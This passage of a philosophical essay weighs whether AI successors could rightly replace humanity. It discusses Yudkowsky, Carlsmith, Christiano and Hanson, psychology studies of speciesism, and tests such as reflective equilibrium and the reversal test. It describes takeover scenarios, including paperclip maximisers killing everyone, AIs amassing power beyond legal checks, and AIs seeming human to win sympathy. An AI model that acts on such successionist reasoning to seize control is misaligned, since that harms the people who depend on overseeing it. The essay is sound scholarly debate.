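A reader of *On the fragility of values*, an online essay on the same subject, objected to the first step. The reader argued that the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide though nobody is trying to maximise it, so perhaps joy and curiosity could also be by-products of something else. But a mind that produced them only as by-products would stop as soon as it found a more efficient way to reach its goal.

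The fourth step is the weakest. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, examines it in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), one of a series of essays on how we should relate to AIs with different values. The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has seen is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become a bad one once people aim at it. In most schools, pupils with better marks have learned more, so teachers who aim at marks and teachers who aim at learning give similar lessons. But someone with unlimited power to raise marks might hand out the answers. In the same way, a goal close to ours might lead to the same ordinary choices as ours, but to different choices among the extreme options that only a superintelligence could reach.

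Carlsmith doesn't think this shows that an AI's goals must be exactly right. We would need to know much more about when the two goals lead to different outcomes, and why. He also reports Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are very particular kinds of small difference. A civilisation with no boredom might be dreadful, but it is hard to see why one with slightly odd taste in music would be worthless.

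It also matters whether a mind lacks one of our values or has an extra one. Suppose an AI maximises U + W, where U measures everything humans value and W measures a foreign goal, such as paperclips, that can add at most 1 point. If the best world by human standards scores 1,000 on U, the AI will never choose a world that scores below 999 on U, because paperclips couldn't make up the difference. *On the fragility of values* concludes that a world run by an AI of this general kind would be good, and that our values are fragile mainly when we first try to define them. But if W had no upper limit, the AI could sacrifice everything humans value for more paperclips.

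The second step has a gap too, because most possible minds may be very unlike the minds that people will build. Bricklayers, for example, mostly make parts of buildings, even though most possible arrangements of bricks aren't houses. Barnett suspects, partly because of a Twitter poll he ran, that many effective altruists dismiss futures run by AIs because they picture a paperclip maximiser, which he calls a stereotype in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that AI developers, unlike bricklayers, don't understand what they are making. The dispute is then about how much control developers have over what an AI ends up wanting, which philosophy can't settle.

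### What would make a successor good

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in 2018 which AIs we could be glad to see flourish even if they weren't trying to do what we want ("unaligned" AIs). He called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than accept a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 100, a good successor has to be worth more than 90. His guess for unaligned AI in general was about 25, though he thought more reflection might lower it to 0 or raise it above 90.

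*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* discusses Christiano's distinction between an AI's moral status and the moral value of its getting what it wants. A tyrant's ability to feel pain is a reason not to torture him, but it isn't a reason to let him rule a country. Christiano worries that kind people will confuse the two. They may begin by arguing that we should care about an AI's welfare and end up happy with whatever it decides to do.

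Some people think of AIs as children who would spread through space and make their own strange sort of art. Christiano thinks it would be just as accurate to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising its own strange sort of profit. Such an AI might also be better than humans at seeming human, and anyone who doubted that it deserved sympathy would look like a monster. He also acknowledges the opposite danger, that people can be cruel to creatures that do deserve sympathy.

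Christiano's main reason for thinking some unaligned AIs would be good successors is the golden rule. Suppose aliens were about to create us and couldn't be sure we would share their values. We would want them to take a chance on us, so perhaps we should take a chance on others. Christiano would find this argument extremely persuasive if the AI were in effect drawn at random from the same range of civilisations as ours. He thinks real AIs will almost certainly differ from such a draw, which makes the matter confusing.

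Christiano imagines simulating the evolution of life until an intelligent civilisation appears, and handing over the real world just before that civilisation reaches our level. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its home and receive another. Selfish ones could cheat by accepting a world and never giving one away. We could therefore test each simulated civilisation and release only those that would have done the same for others. If one in ten passed, we would need about ten attempts. Christiano calls the scheme "completely insane" and doesn't propose trying it.

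The scheme suggests that it would help to know how a mind came to have its values, and whether it was generous to weaker beings when it believed its choices were real. How lovable it seemed would be very weak evidence. But generosity isn't enough by itself, because a civilisation could pass the test and then fill its galaxies with something that bored us. Ruth would also still want to know how well its members lived. Christiano would much rather build an aligned AI, because people could then take their time over these questions.

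*Should The Future Be Human?* lists its requirements more directly. Alexander begins with two stories. In the happy one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember humans fondly, argue about politics and build monuments to great robots of the past. We might understand their art no better than a caveman would understand *Ulysses*, but it would still be art. In the unhappy one, a paperclip maximiser kills everyone. Alexander expects something in between, and how he would feel about it depends on several things.

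Alexander first considers whether successors would be conscious. If all intelligent information processing is conscious, anything able to outcompete us will be conscious too, but perhaps only a few kinds are. He would also find it easier to accept successors who were clearly separate individuals. Millions of copies of one AI model might form something like a nation, or something more like a hive mind. He also hopes successors would have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Even a paperclip maximiser needs physics, but music seems to be an accident of how human brains work, and intense selection for some other goal might remove it.

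Some people hope to avoid the problem by merging with AI, so that the successors would be partly us. Alexander doubts this will happen by default. He points out that surgeons could implant swords in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but the human now adds nothing. He expects that any similar period when merged humans could outperform AI alone will end before the technology for merging is ready.

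He thinks even successors who met every requirement would have no right to replace us by force, because the basic rights to life, liberty and property override the question of who is superior, and it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He adds that aliens who want to kill us "are not as superior to us as they think". The point about aliens is a good one, because a willingness to kill everyone is evidence about a mind's character, but neither this nor the argument from rights favours humans in particular.

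### When caution becomes hostility

Robin Hanson, an economist who once worked in AI research, thinks that much of this worry is prejudice. He accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, which means treating it as an enemy because it is different. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs the charge:

1. People fear future AIs much more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, and more likely to have goals that would make the future worthless.
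2. Neither of these things is true.
3. So the greater fear is an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

Carlsmith replies that some differences do justify fear. If Bob likes to murder people, you should keep him away from your children, and doing so isn't bigotry. The argument therefore depends on the second premise. Hanson expects AIs to think and act roughly like humans because they will fill jobs designed for humans, and he expects laws and incentives to restrain them as they restrain us. Carlsmith objects that an employee can do a job well without sharing the firm's values, and that laws may not protect humans for long if AIs hold nearly all the power.

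Caution can still go too far. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines a sect of humans who love paperclips. They are kind and scrupulously law-abiding, but they spend their spare money on paperclips and keep them in their garages. Most of us would think this was their own business, like collecting stamps. Carlsmith then imagines that the sect becomes more powerful than everyone else combined through hard work and honest trade. Its members will always respect other people's rights and leave them plenty of room, but they will turn most of the galaxies into paperclips.

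Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different wrong from killing everyone. He compares it to two countries racing to settle empty land, whereas murderous AIs would be like an invading army. We may use force against invaders, but not against neighbours just because they have dull hobbies and are getting rich. On this view, caution becomes hostility when we treat a difference in taste as an attack.

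This also affects who should have a say. In 2004 Yudkowsky imagined programmers who could have an AI do whatever they would want if they knew more and thought better. He argued that it would be fairer to include all of humanity. Carlsmith asks why the programmers should stop at humanity if AIs with moral status already share the world by then. Excluding those AIs because they aren't human would be speciesism, and having values that differ from ours would be a reason to exclude many humans too.

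Ruth should find these essays uncomfortable. Carlsmith points out that a utilitarian with enough power would, in theory, kill everyone and use their atoms to make something that produced pleasure more efficiently. He thinks decent people are "nicer" than that because they give weight to what others want, even when they themselves would rather use the resources differently. He thinks someone who woke up among peaceful aliens devoted to paperclips should mostly leave them alone.

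### Other people, and later people

If small differences in values can ruin the future, then other humans are dangerous too. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with blissful lives inside experience machines. Yudkowsky considers such futures nearly worthless, so if these friends still held their views after long reflection, they would be paperclip maximisers to him. Ordinary and negative utilitarians give similar advice about charity, but with unlimited power, ordinary utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty.

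Carlsmith describes the idea that all humans would agree if they thought for long enough as a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Without it, the distrust could extend to everyone but yourself, and then even to the person you will be after you next fall in love or read a good book.

He doesn't accept that conclusion, and he thinks plenty of humans would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. But if the differences among humans are harmless, some differences between humans and AIs may be harmless too. Someone who trusts humans and distrusts all AIs has to believe that differences become dangerous at some point between the two. That is possible, since humans have similar kinds of brains and childhoods, but nobody has shown where that point is.

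Carlsmith suggests that much of the trouble comes from imagining one mind with total power. Humans have never all had the same values, and we live together partly because nobody can impose their own on everyone else. One reader added that if every powerful newcomer with different values made us worse off, ordinary population growth would too, and he doubted that it does. But a balance of power is not enough. A world divided between AIs that want staples and AIs that want thumbtacks would be hardly better than a world of paperclips, so somebody with better values needs enough power to protect those values.

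In a 2023 post, *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, Hanson extends the comparison with humans by arguing that our descendants would soon have values very different from ours even without AI. He assumes that human cultures can change enormously, that they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's pace, twenty years would bring as much change as a thousand years do now, so many of us might still be alive to disagree with those descendants. When readers told him that future humans would still share far more of what they valued, he complained that they couldn't explain why.

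Robin Hanson's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) argues that AIs will be our descendants, because we are giving them our laughter, love, art, law and curiosity, and they will pass these on to the AIs they build. Hanson says fighting them would be an evolutionary mistake, since natural selection favours creatures that help their descendants, even very different ones. But we needn't want what natural selection favours. People who use contraception, for example, often choose to have fewer children than they could. Hanson's claim about inheritance is more important, because he and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether AIs will inherit things like love and curiosity reliably enough.

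Hanson also points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't stop their descendants from changing. Carlsmith replies that this is a poor test, because nearly everyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. Creatures who loved causing suffering would be glad that we hadn't prevented their existence. He would instead ask whether the Greeks would be glad if they understood everything. Perhaps Aristotle would come to see that slavery was wrong and thank us for abolishing it. But Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. If the Greeks would still be horrified after careful thought, their case gives us no reason to welcome changes that would horrify us.

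Hanson's argument, if it works, is mostly a reason to worry about human descendants as well. Carlsmith is still uneasy about trying to control what later people will value, though he doesn't think influencing which people come to exist is brainwashing. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who loves paperclips, and you divert it to a button that will create Bill instead, you haven't changed Sally's mind. He adds that training an AI today is less like this, because it changes a mind that already exists.

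### Is this a preference for humans in disguise?

In material that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call their values cosmopolitan and say this is why they oppose handing the future to an indifferent AI. They argue that most possible minds don't care whether other kinds of mind exist. If such a mind took control, it would probably use up the resources that every other civilisation needed, so people who want a varied future can't give it absolute power. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a "cosmic paradox of tolerance". They would also hate a future that kept 21st-century values forever, and they can imagine creating some minds that don't care about variety, once safeguards were in place.

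This is a good argument against a single indifferent ruler, but it doesn't mention species and gives no reason to reject successors who also like variety. *Unpicking Extinction* quotes Yudkowsky on the sort of reply he would want from people who favour building AI as fast as possible. They could predict that AIs of almost any design would care about other sentient minds for their own sake, look on the universe with wonder, forbid slavery, and raise every human who asked, and no one else, to their own level. That last condition protects existing people but doesn't require anyone to create more.

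Yudkowsky admits that he judges all this by human values, and says that people who call themselves citizens of the cosmos do the same without noticing. They imagine wonderful alien civilisations and don't consider futures full of paperclips. As with the Pebblesorters, using human values is not the same as favouring humans, but human tastes can still affect what we count as a good life. Suppose each mind in Ruth's successor future relives one perfect afternoon forever and never tires of it. If each life is still at level 10, Ruth's total doesn't change, but Yudkowsky would call this future almost worthless. Endless repetition would be terrible for us because we get bored, but these minds don't, so it isn't obvious what they are missing. He can say that discovery and variety are good even for minds that don't want them, but then he is relying on a preference for lives like ours.

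Consciousness is a safer requirement, because without it there may be nobody for whom the future could go well. But Carlsmith urges caution even here. He imagines aliens who deny that we matter because we aren't "schmonscious", meaning that our introspection doesn't work quite like theirs. We would think they had made a terrible mistake, and we could make the same one about our successors.

Tomas can use the fragility argument against an AI that would fill the galaxies with paperclips, but not against kind, curious and conscious successors.

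## What causes the preference for humans, and whether its causes discredit it, 2018 to 2025

Tomas would object even to kind, curious and conscious successors, because they aren't human. A critic can ask how he came to want a human future. If he would want it whether or not there were good reasons to, perhaps he shouldn't trust the preference. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it challenges a belief or preference by pointing to what caused it.

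Such an argument needs facts about psychology, and until recently there weren't many. The psychologist Lucius Caviola, in *The Psychology of Speciesism*, reports finding fewer than 30 papers on speciesism and human-animal relations in 70 years of psychology journals, compared with almost 3,000 on racism.

### Speciesism and other prejudices

In *The Moral Standing of Animals* (2018), Caviola, Everett and Faber built a questionnaire to measure speciesism. They showed 27 statements to 1,108 Americans and kept six. One is that animals always count for less than humans morally. Others concern keeping animals in circuses, trading them like possessions and giving chimpanzees basic legal rights. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average score was 3.64, slightly less speciesist than the midpoint of 4, and people who took the test again four weeks later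 scored much the same.

The researchers then gave 242 people this scale along with standard measures of other attitudes. Speciesism had a correlation of 0.32 with racism, 0.41 with sexism and 0.17 with homophobia, where 0 means no link and 1 means that two scores rise together perfectly. Squaring these correlations shows that speciesism shares about 10 percent of its variation with racism, 17 percent with sexism and 3 percent with homophobia. The overlap with racism is small enough that many speciesists aren't racists.

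Speciesism also had a correlation of 0.42 with social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others. When the researchers controlled for this preference, the link between speciesism and racism fell to 0.01, and the link with homophobia also almost disappeared. The link with sexism fell to 0.20. Perhaps a preference for hierarchy contributes to several of these attitudes.

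Caviola calls the research "purely descriptive", but adds that if racism is wrong and speciesism is psychologically related to it, we might question speciesism too. That relationship is weak evidence against speciesism. If football fans turned out to be more sexist than average, liking football wouldn't be sexist, though a fan might reasonably wonder whether sexism was part of why he liked it.

In the last experiment, 99 students at a British university each chose whether to spend time helping a campaign for chimpanzees' legal rights or one for homeless shelters. As the researchers predicted, the 66 who helped the shelters scored higher on speciesism than the 33 who helped the chimpanzees. But the shelter helpers also reported more concern for other people's troubles and less liking for hierarchy. Some people evidently put humans first out of sympathy rather than a wish to dominate.

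Five of the scale's six statements are about how we may treat animals, so Tomas could get the lowest possible score and still want there to be humans in a thousand years.

### When the minds are equal

Someone might save a human before a pig because she thinks the human has more to lose. In another experiment by Caviola and colleagues, 140 people divided 100 points, which stood for real money, between a charity for severely mentally disabled humans and one for chimpanzees. On average they gave 72 points to the charity for humans, although they rated the chimpanzees as more intelligent.

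In *Humans first* (2022), Caviola, Schubert and colleagues tried to separate species from mental capacity more carefully. They told 250 Americans about mentally impaired humans and chimpanzees, some with lower and some with higher capacities, all equally able to suffer. One human and one chimpanzee had a deadly disease, and there was medicine for only one. When both had the same higher capacities, 78 percent would save the human and 3 percent the chimpanzee. When only the chimpanzee had higher capacities, 66 percent would still save the human and 14 percent the chimpanzee. The rest thought both choices equally right.

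A second experiment, with 253 people, included imaginary chimpanzees with minds as good as a typical human's or better.

| Who has the greater mental capacities | Save the human | Either is equally right | Save the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
| Neither | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| The chimpanzee | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Mental capacity clearly matters to people, but most favour the human even when capacities are equal. These figures show how many people chose each option, not how strong their reasons were, so we can't conclude from them that species accounts for 70/85 of the preference.

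The researchers also cannot be sure that everyone believed the story. In the first experiment they excluded 41 people who rated the chimpanzees' minds below the humans' after reading that they were equal. The story did not make everything else about the two lives equal, so other participants may have imagined that the human had parents who would grieve.

Later experiments in *Humans first* asked whom a nonhuman should save. Many participants judged that members of any species should put their own kind first, which is roughly the agent-relative view that Nozick suggested and Williams defended. Some also tended to think that humans matter more in an absolute sense, so even an alien should save the human. Two people can therefore agree about the medicine for different reasons, and an argument that refutes one reason may not refute the other.

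These experiments show that the preference is common and that beliefs about intelligence don't fully explain it. They can't show that it is right, since majorities have often been wrong about who matters. They also concern individuals who already exist and need help, so they don't show whether the same people would mind if later generations weren't human.

### Children and sinking boats

Young children are much less inclined than adults to put humans first. Wilks (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, asked 207 children aged five to nine and 222 adults to imagine two sinking boats, only one of which they could save. When one boat held a human and the other a dog, 35 percent of the children saved the human, 28 percent saved the dog and the rest couldn't decide. Among adults, 85 percent saved the human and 8 percent the dog. When the choice was between one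 human and 100 dogs, 71 percent of the children saved the dogs, while 61 percent of the adults still saved the human.

The children rated the intelligence and feelings of humans, dogs and pigs much as the adults did, so they weren't simply overestimating dogs. In a second experiment, children had to say what a man who always does the right thing would do. Their answers were similar to those in the first experiment, which suggests they weren't just saying which animal they liked.

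In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) tested 122 people in the United States and 185 in Spain, using a story about magical snow that had made some people and some monkeys very clever and others much less so. In both countries, adults were more inclined than children to save a person over an equally clever monkey. When the monkey was cleverer than any human, children leaned towards saving the monkey, while adults still leaned slightly towards the person. The participants in Spain also chose between one person and five monkeys, and on that choice the difference between children and adults was not statistically significant.

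Wilks suggests that the strong adult preference may be partly an ideology that people absorb in adolescence, as they learn how society uses animals. That is plausible, but the experiments didn't show this shift, since the children's answers didn't change noticeably between ages five and nine. The children in the boat study were also mostly white and from cities, and might never have seen a farm animal put to use.

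Even if the explanation is correct, learning a belief late doesn't discredit it, since people learn many true things late, including that slavery is wrong. Nor is a child's judgement free of society's influence. In Spain, adults tended to favour saving five less clever people over one very clever person, while the children showed no clear tendency either way. Hardly anyone would conclude that growing up had corrupted the adults by making them care about how many people are saved.

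The results weaken the defence that putting one human before a hundred dogs is simply part of human nature, because most seven-year-olds chose the dogs. A milder preference for humans may still come naturally, since more than half the children chose to save a human over a pig.

### When extinction seems uniquely bad

Parfit thought extinction would be far worse than a disaster with survivors, but he expected most people to disagree. Schubert (2018) explained in a talk that Parfit thought they would focus on the individuals who die. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's prediction that most people would disagree, using samples from Britain and the United States with a total of 2,507 people. Participants compared a world with no catastrophe, one in which a catastrophe killed 80 percent of humanity, and one in which it killed everyone. Most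 disagreed with Parfit, as he had expected. Only about a quarter thought the difference between losing 80 percent of humanity and losing everyone was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and losing 80 percent.

The proportion of participants who judged extinction uniquely bad rose when the victims were an animal species, when people became infertile instead of dying, and when the researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences. It rose most, to about three quarters, when the survivors would go on to build a very good future.

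In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, between 66 and 70 percent of American and Chinese participants said that extinction within a century would be bad, and fewer than 10 percent said it would be good. But people's reasons for thinking it bad depend on how they imagine it happening. Someone picturing billions of people being killed has little attention left for the centuries without humans that would follow. In the infertility scenario, where humanity dies out because people can no longer have children, far fewer people die early, so responses to it are probably a better guide to what people think of the loss of humanity itself.

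Ruth could say the result about the very good future shows that people want a good future, and Tomas could say it shows that they want a good human one. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because only human survivors could build that future. To tell them apart, researchers would have to keep the future just as good and change who lives in it.

### Jaquet's debunking argument

Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, sets out the usual form of a debunking argument. Some process explains why we have a moral intuition, the process has nothing to do with whether the intuition is true, and so the intuition is unjustified. François Jaquet, who also compared species with skin colour, has used this form against the belief that human interests matter more than similar animal interests. He traces the belief to two sources, which he has discussed in separate papers. Together his arguments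 run roughly as follows:

1. People believe that human interests matter more largely because they are loyal to their own group and because they want to feel comfortable about eating animals.
2. Either cause would lead people to this belief whether or not it was true.
3. A belief with such causes is unjustified unless there is independent evidence for it.
4. There is little independent evidence, since people who hold the belief rely mainly on finding it obvious.
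5. So the belief is unjustified.

The discomfort arises because most people eat animals but think it wrong to hurt them needlessly. They can ease it by deciding that animals don't matter very much or don't feel very much. Caviola and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had just eaten meat, or expected to eat it soon, attributed less of a mind to animals. As for group loyalty, Jaquet points out that it also produces racist beliefs, which we know to be false, so we shouldn't rely on it when it leads us to favor humans over animals.

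Hopster objects that eating meat may be only one of several causes, and that its importance is hard to judge. The experiments suggest that it isn't the main cause. Most of the adults in the boat experiment saved a human over a dog, and most Americans don't eat dogs or chimpanzees. Perhaps the belief began with farm animals and spread to other animals, but that would need separate evidence.

Guilt about eating animals can't directly explain why Tomas prefers humans to digital minds, because nobody eats digital minds. People might feel a similar discomfort if they came to depend on the labour of conscious machines and wanted an excuse for it. Until then, the more serious objection to Tomas's preference is that it comes from group loyalty.

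Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, found that people prioritized humans over animals more when asked to deliberate than when asked to think emotionally. They suggest that people feel warmly towards animals but, on reflection, assign humans a higher moral status. A critic therefore can't dismiss the preference for humans as something people would drop if they thought about it, though it may still be suspect, because people can also reason their way to a convenient excuse.

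### Parents, strangers and friends

As Street pointed out, natural selection would favour devoted parents whether or not their devotion was right. If such causes discredit loyalty to humanity, they seem to discredit a mother's special concern for her daughter too.

Jaquet could accept this, since he already suspects that favouring one's own child may be a mistake. Most of us would rather reject one of his premises. He could also say that group loyalty has done more harm than parental love, since it has helped to justify slavery and massacres. That is true, but parental love has also done harm, for example by leading many kings to leave their thrones to incompetent heirs. We deal with nepotism by limiting what parents may do for their children, without telling them to love their children less. We could likewise limit what people may do out of loyalty to humanity.

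Ruth's concern for all minds has causes too. Street's dilemma about natural selection already threatened her belief that pain is bad. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that impartial concern is an exception to this dilemma. They thought natural selection should have worked against creatures who cared as much about strangers as about their own families, so reason better explains how we came to accept impartial concern.

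This is a good point about complete impartiality, but natural selection isn't the only thing that might mislead Ruth. People who cared more about animals, as measured by the speciesism scale, also tended to score higher on empathy, and people empathize more readily with some faces than with others. In Wilks's first experiment, children who were regularly around dogs were more willing to save them. Ruth can reply that living with a dog teaches a child something true about dogs, but then Tomas can say the same about his own experience of living with humans.

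Another reply separates beliefs from preferences. A belief whose causes have nothing to do with the truth will be true only by luck, but a preference need not claim that anything is true. Suppose two women became friends because a teacher seated the class alphabetically. The seating plan had nothing to do with how good a friend either would be, but learning this gives them no reason to end the friendship. If Tomas prefers humans only because they are his own kind, as Nina Panickssery does, he can grant all of Jaquet's premises and keep his preference.

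This reply protects less than it seems to. If Tomas also says that human survival is good in itself, or that Ruth is wrong not to care about it, he is stating beliefs, and a debunking argument can apply to them. People also give up preferences after learning what caused them. A man may stop wanting a sports car once he realises that an advertisement made him want it by making him afraid of getting old. The friends can still approve of their friendship after hearing about the seating plan, whereas he no longer approves of wanting the car. So Tomas needs to know whether he would still stand by his preference if he fully understood its causes, which he can't learn from surveys of other people.

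### Why successionist ideas might spread

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to take humanity's place. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, asks why this view might spread, and leaves aside whether it is true. He argues that many people who build AI, or just watch it improve, think it might make humans obsolete or even kill everyone, which is painful to believe, especially for those building it. The pain eases if they believe that humanity's replacement is good, heroic or inevitable. Kulveit expects ideas to spread because they offer this relief, whether or not they are correct.

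This closely resembles Jaquet's argument about meat. An AI developer feels better believing that humanity's heirs will be splendid, just as a meat-eater feels better believing that pigs don't matter much. Anyone who thinks Jaquet's explanation discredits the preference for humans should be just as suspicious of successionism. Hans Moravec, who called intelligent machines our children, was a roboticist, so he had something to gain from finding the prospect of such heirs cheerful.

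There is less evidence for Kulveit's explanation, which is a conjecture about how ideas spread and isn't supported by experiments like those on people who had just eaten meat. A researcher could test it by asking people what they think of AI successors before and after they take jobs at AI companies. Even if Kulveit is right about why many people become successionists, that doesn't show that any premise of Derek Shiller's argument for replacing humanity is false. A reader who accepts the argument because each step seems true need not care that others find it soothing. Similarly, Jaquet's account of group loyalty doesn't refute Cohen's case for keeping valuable things, which relies on judgements about statues and colleges as well as our own species.

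The belief that humans are irreplaceable is comfortable too, because every human has something to gain from it, and so far only humans have taken part in this argument. Language models have never eaten meat and belong to no species, and *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) gave seven of them some of the same dilemmas. When a human and an animal had equal mental capacities, the models showed no preference for either, unlike most adults. When the animal was more capable, they tended to save the animal. Yet in the sinking-boat dilemma, they chose one human over several animals more often than people did. The models aren't neutral either, because they learned from human writing and companies then trained them to answer in certain ways.

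## Ways to test a commitment to humans without relying on gut reaction

Tomas knows some of the possible causes of his preference, but he still has to decide whether to keep it. The thought of a world without humans horrifies him. His horror is evidence that something about the case matters to him, but he can't tell from it what that is or whether it ought to matter.

### The brother and sister

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex once while travelling in France. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy the experience, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, reports that most people quickly say this was wrong and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding until they remember the contraception, or suggest that it might harm the pair, though the story rules this out.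 Many say that they can't explain it but just know it's wrong. Björklund (2003), in *The role of intuition and reasoning in moral judgment*, describes this "moral dumbfounding" as the "stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons".

*The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes other parts of the original experiment. Haidt's team told Virginia students a story about cannibalism, offered them juice after dipping a sterilised cockroach in it, and asked them to sign away their souls after death. For comparison, the team told them about a man who has to steal to save a loved one's life. The team expected students to weigh reasons in that case and to be at a loss for them in the others.

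There is less evidence for moral dumbfounding than its fame suggests. According to *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), a doctoral thesis, the direct evidence came from a single study. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* questions whether the act in the story is as harmless as Haidt claimed. People who aren't convinced it was harmless have a reason for judging it wrong. *Just wrong?* uses a stricter procedure. Participants read replies to the usual justifications, and after each reply they say whether they still think the act is wrong and whether they have a reason. They count as dumbfounded only if they finally choose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason".

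Tomas needn't be ashamed of running out of reasons, since nobody has a further reason for a terminal value. He should worry more about being wrong about what his reasons are. If he says he objects to successors because they might feel nothing, he should imagine learning that they do feel. If he would still object just as much, he is objecting to something else.

### Singer against intuitions

A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people say you should throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. But if the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a footbridge in front of it, most people say you shouldn't. The psychologist Joshua Greene scanned people's brains while they considered cases like these. Areas associated with emotion were more active when the harm was up close, and the few people who approved of pushing the stranger took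 longer to answer.

Singer thinks evolution explains the difference. Our ancestors could kill people by pushing them but not by throwing switches, so only pushing triggers an evolved emotional reaction. He thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing was available a million years ago, and concludes that we should push the stranger. More generally, he thinks we should give our intuitions much less weight. His own view relies on the judgement that five deaths are worse than one, but he thinks this may be a rational intuition that evolution didn't give us.

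Lenman (2015) defends intuitions in *Scepticism about Intuition*, replying that Singer relies on one like everyone else and merely gives it a better name. Berker (2009) adds in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* that no brain scan could have shown Singer that closeness is morally irrelevant. Singer had to judge that for himself, and once he had, he didn't need the scans. Berker also thinks that evolution is just as responsible, directly or indirectly, for our concern about numbers.

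Singer's account of evolution helps Tomas, even though Singer uses it to defend impartial concern. Singer says our ancestors gained no evolutionary advantage from caring about others simply because they belonged to the same species, since they competed mostly with each other. If he is right, the wish for humanity to survive isn't a simple evolved instinct. It may have grown out of loyalty to much smaller groups, just as Ruth's concern for all minds may have grown out of sympathy for a few.

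Lenman thinks only considered judgements, the ones that survive criticism, should carry much weight. To illustrate a reaction that doesn't survive, he tells readers that he belongs to a walking club and asks which is more probable, that he is a philosopher or that he is a philosopher who goes for regular country walks. The second answer tempts many people, but it can't be right, because every philosopher who goes for walks is a philosopher. A short lesson in probability corrects the mistake. Learning what caused a reaction can also be part of this criticism. If you felt uneasy on hearing that a man often gives to charity, then learned that a hypnotist had made the word "often" disgust you, you would sensibly stop thinking badly of him.

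### Adjusting rules and judgements together

The best-known systematic way to test a commitment is to aim for reflective equilibrium, which constructivists also use to check a person's values. John Rawls described the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), adapting an idea that Nelson Goodman had applied to logic. When a principle conflicts with a considered judgement about a case, you change whichever you are less sure of. Norman Daniels defended a wide version, in which you also consider anything else relevant, including rival theories and evidence about where your judgements came from.

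Singer objects that the narrow version of reflective equilibrium treats our existing opinions as data to be explained, as if ethics were a science. He does not object to a version wide enough to let us reject all our ordinary moral beliefs, but he thinks such a version is hardly a method. It can still be useful, because people who use it have to say which belief they are giving up.

Suppose Tomas writes down, "Humans should not be replaced, even by happier minds." He then imagines an incurable disease that makes every human life agony from birth, now and in the future. He would rather let happier minds take over than have more children born into that, so he adds, "as long as human lives are worth living."

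Ruth writes down the principle "Only welfare matters, whoever has it." She then imagines a sleeping hermit. If she painlessly kills him, a machine will create a slightly happier hermit in his place, and nobody will ever know. Under her principle she should kill him, but she is sure that would be wrong. She could say that making such exceptions usually does harm, but this one wouldn't. To keep her judgement, she has to narrow her principle to "Only welfare makes one outcome better than another" and accept a separate rule against killing.

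### The reversal test

In one experiment, researchers gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, at random, then let them swap. About 90 percent kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, note that this could be harmless attachment, but they cite other evidence of irrational status quo bias. They propose a way to detect it:

1. Take a proposal to change some quantity, such as average human intelligence, that you think would make things worse.
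2. Ask whether changing it in the opposite direction would also make things worse.
3. If you think so, explain why the present level should happen to be the best one nearby.
4. If you can't, suspect that you prefer it because it is the present level.

The third step has several good answers. For example, evolution may have found the best ratio of heart size to body size, and the burden of switching to metric units might outweigh the benefits for the United States. A change might also be too risky, or might benefit only people who wouldn't otherwise exist. Bostrom and Ord don't think any of these reasons justifies keeping human intelligence at its present level.

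To apply the test to Tomas, we can vary the proportion of minds that are human. Suppose half are human, half are digital, and all of them live well. We then ask Tomas whether humans should gradually replace the digital minds. If he says no, he seems to favour whoever is already there. Nebel argues that Cohen's conservatism can help such a preference pass the test, while *Against Conservatism About Value* replies that Cohen's principle merely turns status quo bias into a theory. Whichever view is right, Tomas would need to revise his commitment to read "No flourishing kind of mind should be replaced". If he says yes, he isn't just attached to the status quo, but he would have to justify their replacement to the digital minds.

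The test has limits here. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that it is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think, though they also say that it gives less definite answers about very large changes. And if we count only minds capable of argument, 100 percent are now human. That proportion can't rise, so there may be nothing suspicious about thinking that the present level is best.

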